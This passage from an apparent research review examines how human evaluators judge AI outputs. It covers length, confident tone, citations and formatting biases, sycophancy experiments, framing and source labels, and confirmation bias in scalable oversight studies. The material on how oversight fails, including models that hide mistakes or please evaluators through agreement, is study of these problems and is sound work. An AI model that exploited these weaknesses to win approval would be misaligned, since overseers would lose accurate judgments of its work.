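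For such questions, testing how candidates reason may weed out careless people, but it doesn't show who judges accurately. Forum AI gives candidates a mix of pre-scored and ambiguous cases and checks whether their reasoning is thorough and disciplined, rather than whether their answers match its own. Larrick and Feiler see a danger in using a type of reasoning as the standard of expertise. Thorough reasoning from a false premise can still lead to a wrong verdict, and the strictest and the most lenient psychiatrist could both explain their scores.

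In the detection experiment, Russell and colleagues could select good detectors of AI text without being good at detecting it themselves, because they knew the answers. They tested people, noted the best performer's occupation, then recruited and tested others like that person. But good results on one model did not guarantee good results on the next. One frequent user caught all 30 articles written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 5 of the 30 written by o1-Pro, a reasoning model OpenAI released during the experiments. That evaluator had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. The majority vote still caught 29 of the 30 because the other four evaluators did not share the mistake, but a developer who had hired only that evaluator would have needed a new test to discover the problem.

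## Content: which AI outputs people can judge

The evaluator who detected all 30 articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 5 of the 30 by o1-Pro was equally skilled both times, so the difference came from the articles. Content can cause a good evaluator to fail in several different ways, and the label "hard to judge" covers all of them.

### Four properties that affect judgment

A judgment is difficult if people tend to get it wrong even when they know the standard, have all the evidence and can take their time. An old false proof starts with two equal, nonzero numbers, a and b. Multiplying both sides of a = b by a gives a² = ab. Subtracting b² from both sides gives a² − b² = ab − b², which factors into (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Dividing both sides by a − b leaves a + b = b. Since a = b, this means 2b = b, so 2 = 1. The rules of algebra determine which step is wrong, every step is shown, and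 reading the proof takes a minute. People can still miss that dividing by a − b breaks the rules because a − b is zero.

Almost anyone can tell at a glance whether a photograph shows a bus, even though nobody has written a rule that separates buses from vans and trams in every possible picture.

Checking can also take a long time. To check the index of a 900-page book, an evaluator turns to each page listed and looks for the word. The work requires no expertise, the standard is clear, and all the evidence is in the book, but the job might take a week.

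Finally, evaluators may not have access to the evidence they need. Suppose an AI coding agent reports that its program passed every test. Even a beginner could check this claim by reading the test log, but an evaluator who receives only the report can't.

These problems need different remedies. A mathematician will judge the false proof better than a beginner, but neither can see a missing log. More time helps evaluators with the index but not with the log. A developer who knows only that evaluators did badly can't tell whether they needed more expertise, more time or the missing log.

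The effort of checking may explain some errors on a task that looked easy. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, asked 124 crowd workers to check hotel "highlights", short promotional lines that a language model had written from hotel descriptions. The workers could see each description and marked any words in the highlight that it did not support. Experts in the hotel business then reviewed 60 of the marks and found no error in 32 of them. The problem was worse with longer descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the description marked it as an error, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the search function.

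Inattention is another possible explanation. Only 24% of the evaluators passed the attention checks, which included a description of a Dubai hotel with a view of the Hudson River. Agreement between evaluators did not reveal the problem with longer descriptions. Two evaluators assessed each highlight, and their marks overlapped slightly more on long descriptions than on short ones (0.34 against 0.28, where 1 is perfect overlap).

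When outputs take a lot of effort to check, people may give more weight to obvious defects than to important ones. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had crowd workers look for ten kinds of error in model outputs. Agreement was 0.94 on whether a model had refused to answer, but only 0.64 on whether the answer contained factual errors, which take much more effort to check. Other crowd workers rated the overall quality of the same outputs. Refusals lowered their ratings most, and factual errors far less. These raters may have found refusals more annoying, but they could also have missed many of the factual errors.

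### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis and colleagues at AISI, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, according to how clear their criteria are. People can verify success on crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. For fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies or recognizing objects in pictures, it is harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree.

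People can misjudge crisp tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues mention that language models write compelling but false proofs. A task that looks crisp can also contain fuzzy ones. An AI agent that searches another model for dangerous behaviour may return a definite list of failures, but it must first decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it sees.

Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about "hard to supervise" tasks, their term for fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition suggest why spotting a bus in a picture is not one of them. The cues are in the picture, and people have learned them from thousands of examples, with someone to correct them as children when they called a lorry a bus. Their remaining mistakes, such as overlooking a bus in the background, are mostly random, so a second or third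 evaluator will usually catch them.

Bowkis and colleagues' example of the other kind is the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. The idea was natural because sound travels through air and ocean waves through water. Physicists had learned from the same examples and made the same mistake, so polling more of them wouldn't have helped. They abandoned the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues think that fields such as physics correct their errors well because their hypotheses are easy to test, and that psychology, where verification is harder, does so less effectively.

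Some fuzzy tasks also lead evaluators to err in a predictable direction. Bowkis and colleagues single out the task of combining several pieces of evidence that may share a flaw. Suppose a developer runs five safety tests, each of which misses a dangerous system 20% of the time. If the tests fail independently, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases, since 0.2⁵ = 0.00032. If all five depend on the same assumption and fail only when it is false, they will all miss the system 20% of the time. The five reports may look the same in either case, so an evaluator who assumes that the tests are independent will be too confident whenever they share a flaw.

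### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Judging a research proposal is a fuzzy task, but someone can later test the judgment by carrying out the proposal. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, did this with proposals for new ways of prompting language models. In an earlier study, experts had scored the proposals without knowing whether each came from human researchers or from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one proposal to carry out, on a topic they had said they preferred. Human researchers had written 19 of the proposals, and the AI system had written 24.

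The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote short papers about the results. They could change details, such as which dataset to use, but not the proposed method. A new panel of 58 experts then reviewed the papers and the code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
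|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the experiments and lower on all four afterwards. With 43 projects, the final gap could be due to chance, but the larger drop in the AI ideas' scores is much less likely to be. The experts had expected the AI ideas to work better, and the results gave no sign that they did. The early scores were also a poor guide to individual ideas, since in most cases they correlated only weakly with the later ones.

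The first group of experts had no results, so they often assumed the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. Almost all of the later reviewers considered the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable metrics and high computing costs that the first group had mostly overlooked. The AI system's plans were also less feasible. Six of its proposals included human evaluation studies, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring, but excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

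The later scores are still opinions, though they draw on evidence that didn't exist before. Effort may account for some of the drop, because researchers working on AI ideas spent an average of 94 hours, while those working on human ideas spent 113. But reviewers scored the two groups almost the same on code quality and on how faithfully they followed the proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old, so the study is better evidence of how experts judge proposals than of how good AI ideas are now.

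The experts couldn't tell which ideas would work because the proposals had no results. This doesn't explain why they preferred the AI proposals, since the human proposals had no results either. Surface features are one possible reason, but Si and colleagues' experiment did not isolate their effect.

### Length and confident tone

A surface feature can lead evaluators to misjudge whether an output is correct, and researchers can detect these mistakes only when they know the correct answer. It can also change which output people prefer, which may not be a mistake.

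*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) found that people were more confident in a language model's answer when the explanation with it was longer. The questions had known answers, and participants estimated how likely the model's answer was to be correct. For the same answer, some people saw a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), others a short one (a median of 24 to 34), and others only a phrase such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

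Steyvers and colleagues also calculated how often people rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single phrase, a difference that could be due to chance. The extra words therefore raised people's trust in right and wrong answers alike. Most of the evaluators lacked specialist knowledge, and experts might have used the long explanations to find mistakes. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which are all now old.

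More recent evidence on length comes from arenas, websites where people put a question to two unnamed AI models and vote for the better response. Researchers often analyse these votes with a version of the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ × (feature of A − feature of B)

The "strength" terms account for one model being more popular overall. The coefficient γ (gamma) measures how strongly a feature such as length is associated with winning once that popularity is accounted for. A positive γ doesn't prove that the feature caused the votes, because longer answers, for example, may also differ in other ways.

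*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on models that can search the web. The coefficient for length was 0.334 overall, but only 0.156 for questions that asked for a simple fact. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studied about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. A one-standard-deviation increase in length went with 44.6% better odds of winning when the answers were short, but only 6.3% when they were already long. Both studies measured only preference. People who wanted complete answers would vote in much the same way, and wanting a complete answer isn't an error.

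Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone makes errors harder to spot. They instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, then compared the errors crowd workers marked with those the researchers found in a sample of the outputs. The crowd workers missed some factual errors, and they missed more when the writing was assertive. By the researchers' count, the cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, perhaps because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowd workers marked more in the cautious answers. Tone therefore seems to have made the crowd workers' judgments less accurate, although the researchers admit that their own marks are not strictly unbiased.

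In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, people were much more confident in a model's answer when it came with the word "sure" than when it came with "somewhat sure" or "not sure". This was a reasonable response to the wording. When Steyvers and colleagues selected only the cases in which the phrase matched the probability the model had assigned to its answer, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who had read the models' ordinary explanations.

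### Citations and formatting

Citations can help an evaluator check an answer only if she opens them. Miroyan and colleagues found that responses with more citations tended to win more votes. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to label whether each cited page supported, contradicted or was irrelevant to the claim beside it. Supporting and irrelevant citations were both associated with winning more votes, with coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

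People may have counted the citations without reading them, since the number is easy to see and checking the sources takes time. But Miroyan and colleagues only observed votes and didn't vary the citations themselves, so the answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in some other way. The votes also don't show whether anyone believed a false claim because it had a citation. An experiment could test this by attaching irrelevant sources to true and false statements and asking evaluators which statements were true.

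Of the formatting features, Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold text had the strongest link with winning. Answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 19.0% better odds of winning after adjusting for other formatting, and 11.0% better odds after also adjusting for length and language features. Lists seemed to matter when considered alone, but almost all of that effect disappeared in the full analysis. Zilinskas and colleagues warn against reading any of these figures as the effect of one feature, because long answers tend to contain both lists and bold text. The combined effect is still large enough to matter to developers, since adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

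The link with bold text was weaker in longer conversations. In the full analysis, it fell from 15.8% to 3.1% when people had written more than one message before voting. They may have relied less on appearance once they had more to judge by, but people who continue a conversation may also differ from those who stop after one answer.

In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of texts. One text in each pair was plain prose and the other used Markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold text. They preferred the Markdown text in 57% of their 60 verdicts, which could easily happen if they had no preference. Four of the five language models that judged the same pairs chose Markdown 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did, so results from AI judges are a poor guide to how strongly formatting sways people.

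### Agreement with the evaluator

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, different instructions about how far to agree with people. They first tested each version on questions with known answers while a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong one. The version told to put accuracy first ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the version told to put agreement first. On another test without the arguing, all versions scored about the same, so the instructions had not changed what the model knew.

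Two hundred people then each used one version to discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics. They rated the accuracy-first version lower than the ordinary one by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust, on five-point scales. They rated the more agreeable versions no higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with people often.

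These results don't show that people preferred wrong answers. The policy questions had no answer key, and the people in the discussions never saw the test on which the versions differed in accuracy. The accuracy-first version may also have sounded cold when it disagreed. Naveed and Fain point out that they did not separate agreement from warmth and tone.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also reports higher ratings for AI that sides with the user. In two experiments, people rated the quality of its responses 9% higher on average. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose the agreeable one when asked which they would most like to continue with. Those who chose it often said it had understood them best, but they were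 no more likely than those who chose another AI to say their choice had given the most useful advice. They may have correctly identified the AI they most wanted to continue with, but a developer would be mistaken to treat that choice as a judgment of the advice.

### When surface features are good evidence

If surface features told evaluators nothing about quality, relying on them would be mere bias. Among human authors they can tell a reader a lot, because someone who understands a subject usually finds it easier to write about it fluently and precisely. How much a reader should infer from polished writing depends on who produces it:

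odds that the author is competent = odds before reading × (share of competent authors who write polished text ÷ share of other authors who do)

Suppose half of all authors are competent, and that 80% of the competent ones and 20% of the others write polished text. Competent authors are then four times as likely to write polished text, so a reader who sees it should be 80% sure that its author is competent. Now suppose everyone uses a language model that polishes every text. Both groups are then equally likely to produce polished text, so the probability falls to 50%, but a reader who judges polish as she did before will still be 80% sure.

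Something like this has happened to job applications. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied an online freelance marketplace before and after it gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. With the tool, workers' letters matched the job advertisements more closely, but the correlation between a close match and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. The drop was larger among experienced employers, and employers began to pay more attention to work histories. They evidently stopped trusting a cue that had lost its value. Seeing how the people they hired performed may have helped them notice, but evaluators in preference training usually get no such feedback.

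*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that complex writing went with better peer-review outcomes among manuscripts written without AI, but with worse outcomes among those written with its help. Researchers may be using elaborate AI prose to cover weak research. Reviewers may also have recognized the AI prose and marked it down, in which case the research itself need not have been worse.

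In text written entirely by AI, surface features may still carry some information. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to use complex language and, in their own checks, found fewer factual errors in the complex answers. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the Compar:IA ranking with an index that combines models' results on many capability tests. If the preference for formatting were pure bias, removing its influence from the ranking should have raised the correlation between the two. Across the 38 models on both lists, the correlation was 0.717 before this adjustment and 0.703 after it. The difference is too small to show that the adjustment made the ranking worse, but there is no sign that it helped. The index is also an imperfect measure of what French users wanted from their answers.

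Bold text may not identify the better of two answers from the same model, even if better models use more of it. Zilinskas and colleagues found that the link between bold text and votes was 29.1% when they ignored which model had written each answer, and 11.0% when they accounted for the model. Much of the link therefore came from differences between models. In preference training, evaluators often compare two answers from one model, so a cue that helps to rank different models may be useless.

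Agreement can be good evidence too. Suppose an evaluator and an AI each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and make their mistakes independently. Both are right on 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%, so when they agree, their answer is right 94% of the time (64 ÷ 68). When they disagree, the AI is right only half the time. The evaluator therefore has good reason to trust the AI more when it agrees with her. But if the AI simply repeats her opinion, they always agree, and their answer is right 80% of the time, as often as hers would be without the AI.

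A developer can find out whether a feature helps people judge correctness by counting how often it appears in a model's right and wrong answers to questions with known answers. If right and wrong answers are equally likely to be long, length is not evidence of correctness for that model on that kind of question. The developer would need to repeat the count for each new model, especially after training on human judgments, which can teach a model to add whatever features evaluators reward.

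## Framing: how the question and prior beliefs change the judgment

Framing is anything outside an output that changes how evaluators judge it. A developer can change evaluators' verdicts on an answer by rewording the question, showing a different answer first, replacing a five-point scale with a choice between two answers, naming an author, displaying a score that someone has already given, or mentioning that the model is usually right. Length and confident tone are surface features because they are part of the output. If a chatbot writes "I am sure" in its answer, that phrase is a surface feature, while a developer's notice that the chatbot is usually right is framing.

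Framing effects are fairly easy to detect. A developer can show the same outputs to two randomly chosen groups under two framings, and any difference beyond chance must come from the framing. The developer can do this without knowing the right answers, just as Bertrand and Mullainathan didn't need to know which applicants deserved a reply, but does need them to find out which framing leads to better judgments. Some framing also gives evaluators true and useful information, such as that a model is right 75% of the time.

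### Wording, examples and order

Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020), in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?*, describe how the wording of an evaluation could favour one system over another. Asking "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?" suggests that A is more fluent, while asking how the two sentences compare does not.

Instructions can also reveal what the researcher hopes to find. Suppose he has built a system that makes sentences more formal and always ends them with a full stop. If the instructions describe full stops as more formal than exclamation marks, evaluators can guess which sentence he wants them to choose, and crowd workers who depend on him for payment have a reason to choose it. Psychologists call such hints demand characteristics. Schoch and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment in which people who knew their interviewer had developed one of two systems tended to prefer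 that system, even when it was worse.

Examples in the evaluators' instructions can act as anchors, meaning starting points from which people adjust too little. A researcher who has spent months reading his own system's sentences may pick examples that resemble them. Evaluators comparing his system with another would then judge both by a standard that favors his system.

These cases are hypothetical, and Schoch and colleagues didn't measure how much such wording changes judgments of generated text. They did review 81 papers on text generation from 2019 and 2020. Of the 51 that used human evaluation, only 8 gave the exact wording of the questions, so readers of the other 43 can't tell whether the questions were leading.

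The order of the answers can also matter, if evaluators favour whichever comes first. Suppose an evaluator picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A developer who always puts his new model's answer first will see it win 60% of its comparisons with an equally good rival. If he randomises the order, it will win about 50%. Randomising makes the overall comparison fair, but when one answer is slightly better, the evaluator will still sometimes pick the worse one because it came first. Those errors may not matter for ranking two models over thousands of comparisons, but in preference training they become part of the training data.

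### Ratings and choices between two answers

Developers can ask for a score for each output or for a choice between two. The main attraction of the choice is that it removes differences in strictness. Suppose that each rating is a sum:

rating = quality of the output + leniency of the evaluator + random error

If one evaluator judges both A and B, her leniency is the same for each, so it disappears from the difference:

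rating of A − rating of B = quality of A − quality of B + difference between the random errors

Jafari and colleagues had both their strictest and their most lenient psychiatrist rate every response, so each model got the same mix of strictness. If the strictest had rated one model's responses and the most lenient had rated another's, the second model would have looked better just because its rater was more lenient. Asking psychiatrists to choose between pairs of responses would also have avoided this problem.

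Averaging can also deal with such differences. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people scored how well captions matched images. Their individual scores agreed only moderately, but their average correlated at 0.93 with the reference scores and differed from them by about half a point. This is consistent with people using the scale differently in ways that mostly cancel out. It doesn't show whether they would have been more accurate at choosing between captions.

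Recent studies that directly compare grading responses one at a time with grading them in pairs have mostly used AI evaluators. *MENLO* (2025) had language models grade responses in 47 languages both ways. The models gave each response its own grade in either format, but they identified the better response up to 18% more accurately when they saw two together. Seeing a pair also worked better than seeing a single response along with three graded examples. A second response may give the evaluator something concrete to compare against. This might help people too, but the experiment didn't test them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that AI evaluators' scores can conflict with the choices they make when comparing two responses. It also tested human evaluators and described their consistency as "far from perfect".

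Choosing between two answers doesn't show how good either one is, as a score would. If two chatbots both recommend a fatal dose and one explains it more clearly, an evaluator can correctly choose the clearer answer, and the developer won't learn that both are dangerous. Seeing a terrible answer may also make a mediocre one look good. Choices are therefore better suited to ranking models than to deciding whether any of them is safe to release.

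### The name of the author

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a source label changes how well people judge an argument. In the study, 505 Americans each rated 32 news comments for logical accuracy on a five-point scale. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as arguing that a practice is right because it is traditional. Depending on their group, participants saw the comments labeled as written by a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, or saw them without a label. In fact, people had written all of the comments with AI assistance.

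The labels had a large effect on ratings of the flawed comments but little effect on ratings of the sound ones, which averaged 3.84.

| Label | Logical accuracy of flawed comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Without a label, people rated flawed comments almost a point and a half below sound ones. When they believed a human had written the comments, the gap shrank to about half a point. The "AI" label had little effect compared with no label, so labeling mainly made people less critical of supposedly human writing rather than harsher towards AI.

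The logical accuracy scores are ratings, so they don't show how many fallacies people caught. But since the flaws were in the comments whatever the label, a smaller gap between the scores of flawed and sound comments means people distinguished them less well. The trust ratings don't support the same conclusion, because there is no correct amount of trust to compare them with. People also gave them after rating all the comments, so their greater trust in the "human" commenters may have resulted from noticing fewer mistakes rather than caused it.

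People reported similar confidence under all four labels, even though some groups did worse. The two groups with mainly human labels also finished about three minutes sooner, in 25 minutes on average. Nahar and colleagues interpret this as evidence that these groups relied more on the label and thought less about the arguments. These groups might also have been faster because they found fewer problems to think about.

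The experiment used short comments on fairly neutral topics, and people probably saw many more fallacies than they would in ordinary reading. Even expert annotators disagree substantially about the fallacies in this collection. The order of the comments had no significant effect. The labels also did not significantly change the ratings of three language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, after Nahar and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

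The result suggests that evaluators comparing AI writing with human writing may overlook flaws in the human text if they know which one it is, which would make the AI look worse than it is. The bias may go the other way in other settings, since Nahar and colleagues also cite research in which people preferred AI advice when they thought the AI was more capable.

### When evaluators already know the model's answer

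An evaluator who has seen a model's answer may judge the evidence differently from one who hasn't. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and neglect evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that fits one's beliefs. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how these biases affect scalable oversight, the set of methods that let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge unaided.

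The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language, and each had two possible answers. For every question, the freelancers first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimates. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and revised their estimates again.

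Half of the freelancers also received research guidelines. For each of its answers, GPT-4 had written six questions about what a person might look into to check that answer. For a translation into Lojban, for example, it suggested looking up the exact meanings of two verbs.

The freelancers each did about 16 hours of research but were no more accurate than GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions. They were right on 73% with the guidelines and 74% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

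Accuracy is a poor measure of oversight here. An evaluator who always agrees with GPT-4 is right on about 75% of the questions but catches none of its mistakes. A developer who used her verdicts to score GPT-4 would conclude that it was right every time.

The freelancers responded somewhat to the evidence. In the group without guidelines, the odds they gave to GPT-4's answer grew by a factor about twice as large when the answer was right as when it was wrong. But their confidence in its wrong answers was also higher after the online research than before. When Recchia and colleagues asked for explanations, freelancers often said the research had turned up nothing against GPT-4's answer. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

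Finding no evidence against an answer is a good reason to trust it only if the search would probably have found some. Suppose that an answer has a 75% chance of being right, that research exposes a wrong answer with probability d, and that it never casts doubt on a right one. If an evaluator finds nothing against the answer, then:

P(answer is right | nothing found) = 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × (1 − d))

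If the research would expose 90% of wrong answers, the evaluator should now be 97% sure that the answer is right. If it would expose only 10% of them, she should be 77% sure, barely more than before. The freelancers' research was probably closer to the second case. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested guidelines were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, and many would have taken a long time to follow up.

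By this calculation, even a perfectly rational person would become somewhat more confident in a wrong answer after a fruitless search. The rise in confidence therefore doesn't prove confirmation bias, though the freelancers' explanations fit it. A better test would compare the freelancers with people who did the same research before seeing GPT-4's answer. The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), mentions a group of only ten people who worked without AI answers.

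The guidelines may even have lowered accuracy. Among the first 67 freelancers, those with guidelines were right 72% of the time, against 74% for those without. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some people followed the guidelines mechanically instead of questioning the answer. The difference disappeared among the 39 who took part later, with revised instructions and a bonus for each correct answer. It is unclear whether these changes removed the difference or the first result was a fluke.

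An earlier experiment tried a different way of reducing the bias. Each of 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about four problems from similar fields. Half first read two arguments that the model had written, one for each possible answer. The model alone was right 75% of the time, people who had read both arguments 73%, and the others 69%. Recchia and colleagues also found that people who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model had got wrong. They hadn't planned this analysis, so the result needs repeating, but older research on confirmation bias also found that it helps to consider the opposite possibility.

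In that experiment, some people managed to check the model. Recchia and colleagues read 72 conversations in which people answered correctly although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. Catching contradictions may not work with a model that makes consistent mistakes or deliberately hides them.

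Recchia and colleagues restrict their conclusions to the simple methods they tested and to questions with two possible answers. They note that experts might show less bias, because they would find the answers easier to evaluate. The main experiment used a version of GPT-4 from 2023. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes on these questions, but the mistakes it did make might be harder for a layperson to find.

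### A gain without any checking

In an influential earlier study, from 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues got more encouraging results. They found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the model alone or people without it. They suggested that these people succeeded partly by cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and proposed a simpler explanation for part of the result. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

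Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses the others, each of which has four options. She will get about 55 right. A model that is right 70% of the time, both on the questions she knows and on the others, will get 70 right. If she answers the 40 she knows and copies the model on the other 60, she will get 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 82 right. That is more than she or the model would get alone, even though she hasn't checked any of the model's answers.

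The gain over the model comes entirely from the questions she knows:

gain = share of questions the person knows × model's error rate on those questions

In the example, the gain is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 percentage points. If a better model makes errors on only 2% of the questions she knows, the gain falls to less than one point. On the questions she doesn't know, she passes on every mistake the model makes. Such a method therefore stops helping as models improve, and it never helps with questions beyond the evaluator's knowledge, where developers most need oversight.

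The reanalysis gives some support to this explanation. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. They did best when they sent none. If cross-examination had caused the gain, one might expect longer conversations to produce more right answers. But people probably asked more about harder questions, which they were more likely to get wrong anyway, so the pattern doesn't show that the conversations were useless.

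Bowman and colleagues also found a gain on QuALITY, a test with questions about long stories. People had only five minutes per question, too little to read the whole story, so they would rarely have known the answer already. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on this test. Their explanation doesn't account for the gain, which may have come from people combining what they read with what the model told them.

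### Experts who have already given a score

The freelancers' first estimates were barely better than even, so they had no strong opinion to defend against GPT-4. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) studied people who had already made a considered judgment. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 educational videos and, before seeing any AI scores, gave each video ten scores from 1 to 5 for qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. In a second round, they saw an AI system's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores.

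Dong and colleagues told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had changed some of its scores by at least two points. The analysis included 26 of these planted errors. The experts clearly disagreed with them 44% of the time, compared with 10% for correct AI scores. They noticed larger errors more often, catching 29% of those off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

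The experts caught fewer than half of the planted errors, but the errors rarely misled them. They revised only 21% of their 312 scores after seeing a planted error, and only 17% of those revisions (about 11) moved towards the error and away from the reference score. Dong and colleagues say the experts often recognized bad AI scores without changing their own. Keeping one's own score is usually the right response to someone else's mistake.

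The experts also revised only 17% of their scores when the AI was correct. They may have been attached to their first scores, which would make them resist good advice as well as bad. The study can't show how much the first round mattered, because no group saw the AI scores before giving its own.

On the scores that Dong and colleagues left unchanged, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 points in the first round to 0.73 in the second. But a single researcher set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments, and this could favour scores that moved towards the AI. With references based only on the experts' original scores, the improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points. Some of the improvement might also have come from judging the videos a second time, since no group rejudged them without the AI.

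Agreement between the experts also rose, from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 to 0.50. Dong and colleagues treat this as independent evidence that the system helped the experts judge more consistently. It doesn't show that they judged more accurately, because they had all seen the same AI scores, and following those scores would have raised agreement even if the scores had been wrong.

### What hiding information can fix

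Developers can protect against these effects by blinding evaluators (hiding information that might sway them) or by recording their judgments before revealing that information. Neither method works against every kind of framing.

| Framing | Hiding it | Recording a judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Works unless the writing reveals its source | Protects the first judgment |
| Score or answer from an AI | Works while it stays hidden | Protects the first judgment, but later ones can still shift |
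| Belief that the model is usually right | Works only if evaluators can't tell that they are judging that model | No protection if they already hold the belief |
| Order of outputs | Impossible, but randomising balances the effect overall | No protection |
| Wording, examples and response scale | Impossible, since evaluators need them to answer | No protection |

Hiding a label doesn't always hide the source. In Russell and colleagues' study, frequent users of language models recognized almost all the AI articles without any label, so a developer can't blind evaluators like them by deleting the author's name. A model's reputation is also hard to hide. Recchia and colleagues point out that evaluators may guess a model's answer, and lean towards it, before they see it. Evaluators judging the safety of a capable model may assume it is safe because it has been right about so much else.

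Evaluators who record a judgment first also need a sound basis for it. The freelancers wrote down their estimates before they saw GPT-4's answers, but they still grew more confident in its mistakes. Their early estimates let the researchers measure the change but did little to prevent it. For a legal question, a developer could have evaluators finish their research before they see the model's answer, though this takes longer than checking an answer they already have. An evaluator can't judge an essay before reading it, so the most a developer can do is collect her score before she sees anyone else's.

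The organisers of ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, used this order. Reviewers submitted their reviews of research papers before some of them received AI suggestions for improving the reviews. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites the organisers' finding that about a quarter of the reviews changed afterwards. The suggestions were about clarity, tone and detail, so the changes don't show that reviewers became better or worse at judging papers. But the organisers still had the original reviews, which the AI's suggestions could not have influenced.

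Hiding an AI's opinion from evaluators can also keep them from learning about a real mistake. One video in Dong and colleagues' study explained meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and placed DNA copying at the wrong stage. All 12 experts accepted the explanation when they judged it without the AI, but the AI pointed out the mistake. A developer who wants the most accurate score for the video should let the experts see the AI's comment. To find out how good the AI is, the developer should instead use the scores the experts gave before seeing the comment, and have someone who knows more biology check the cases where the experts and the AI disagree.

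## State: fatigue, time pressure and attention

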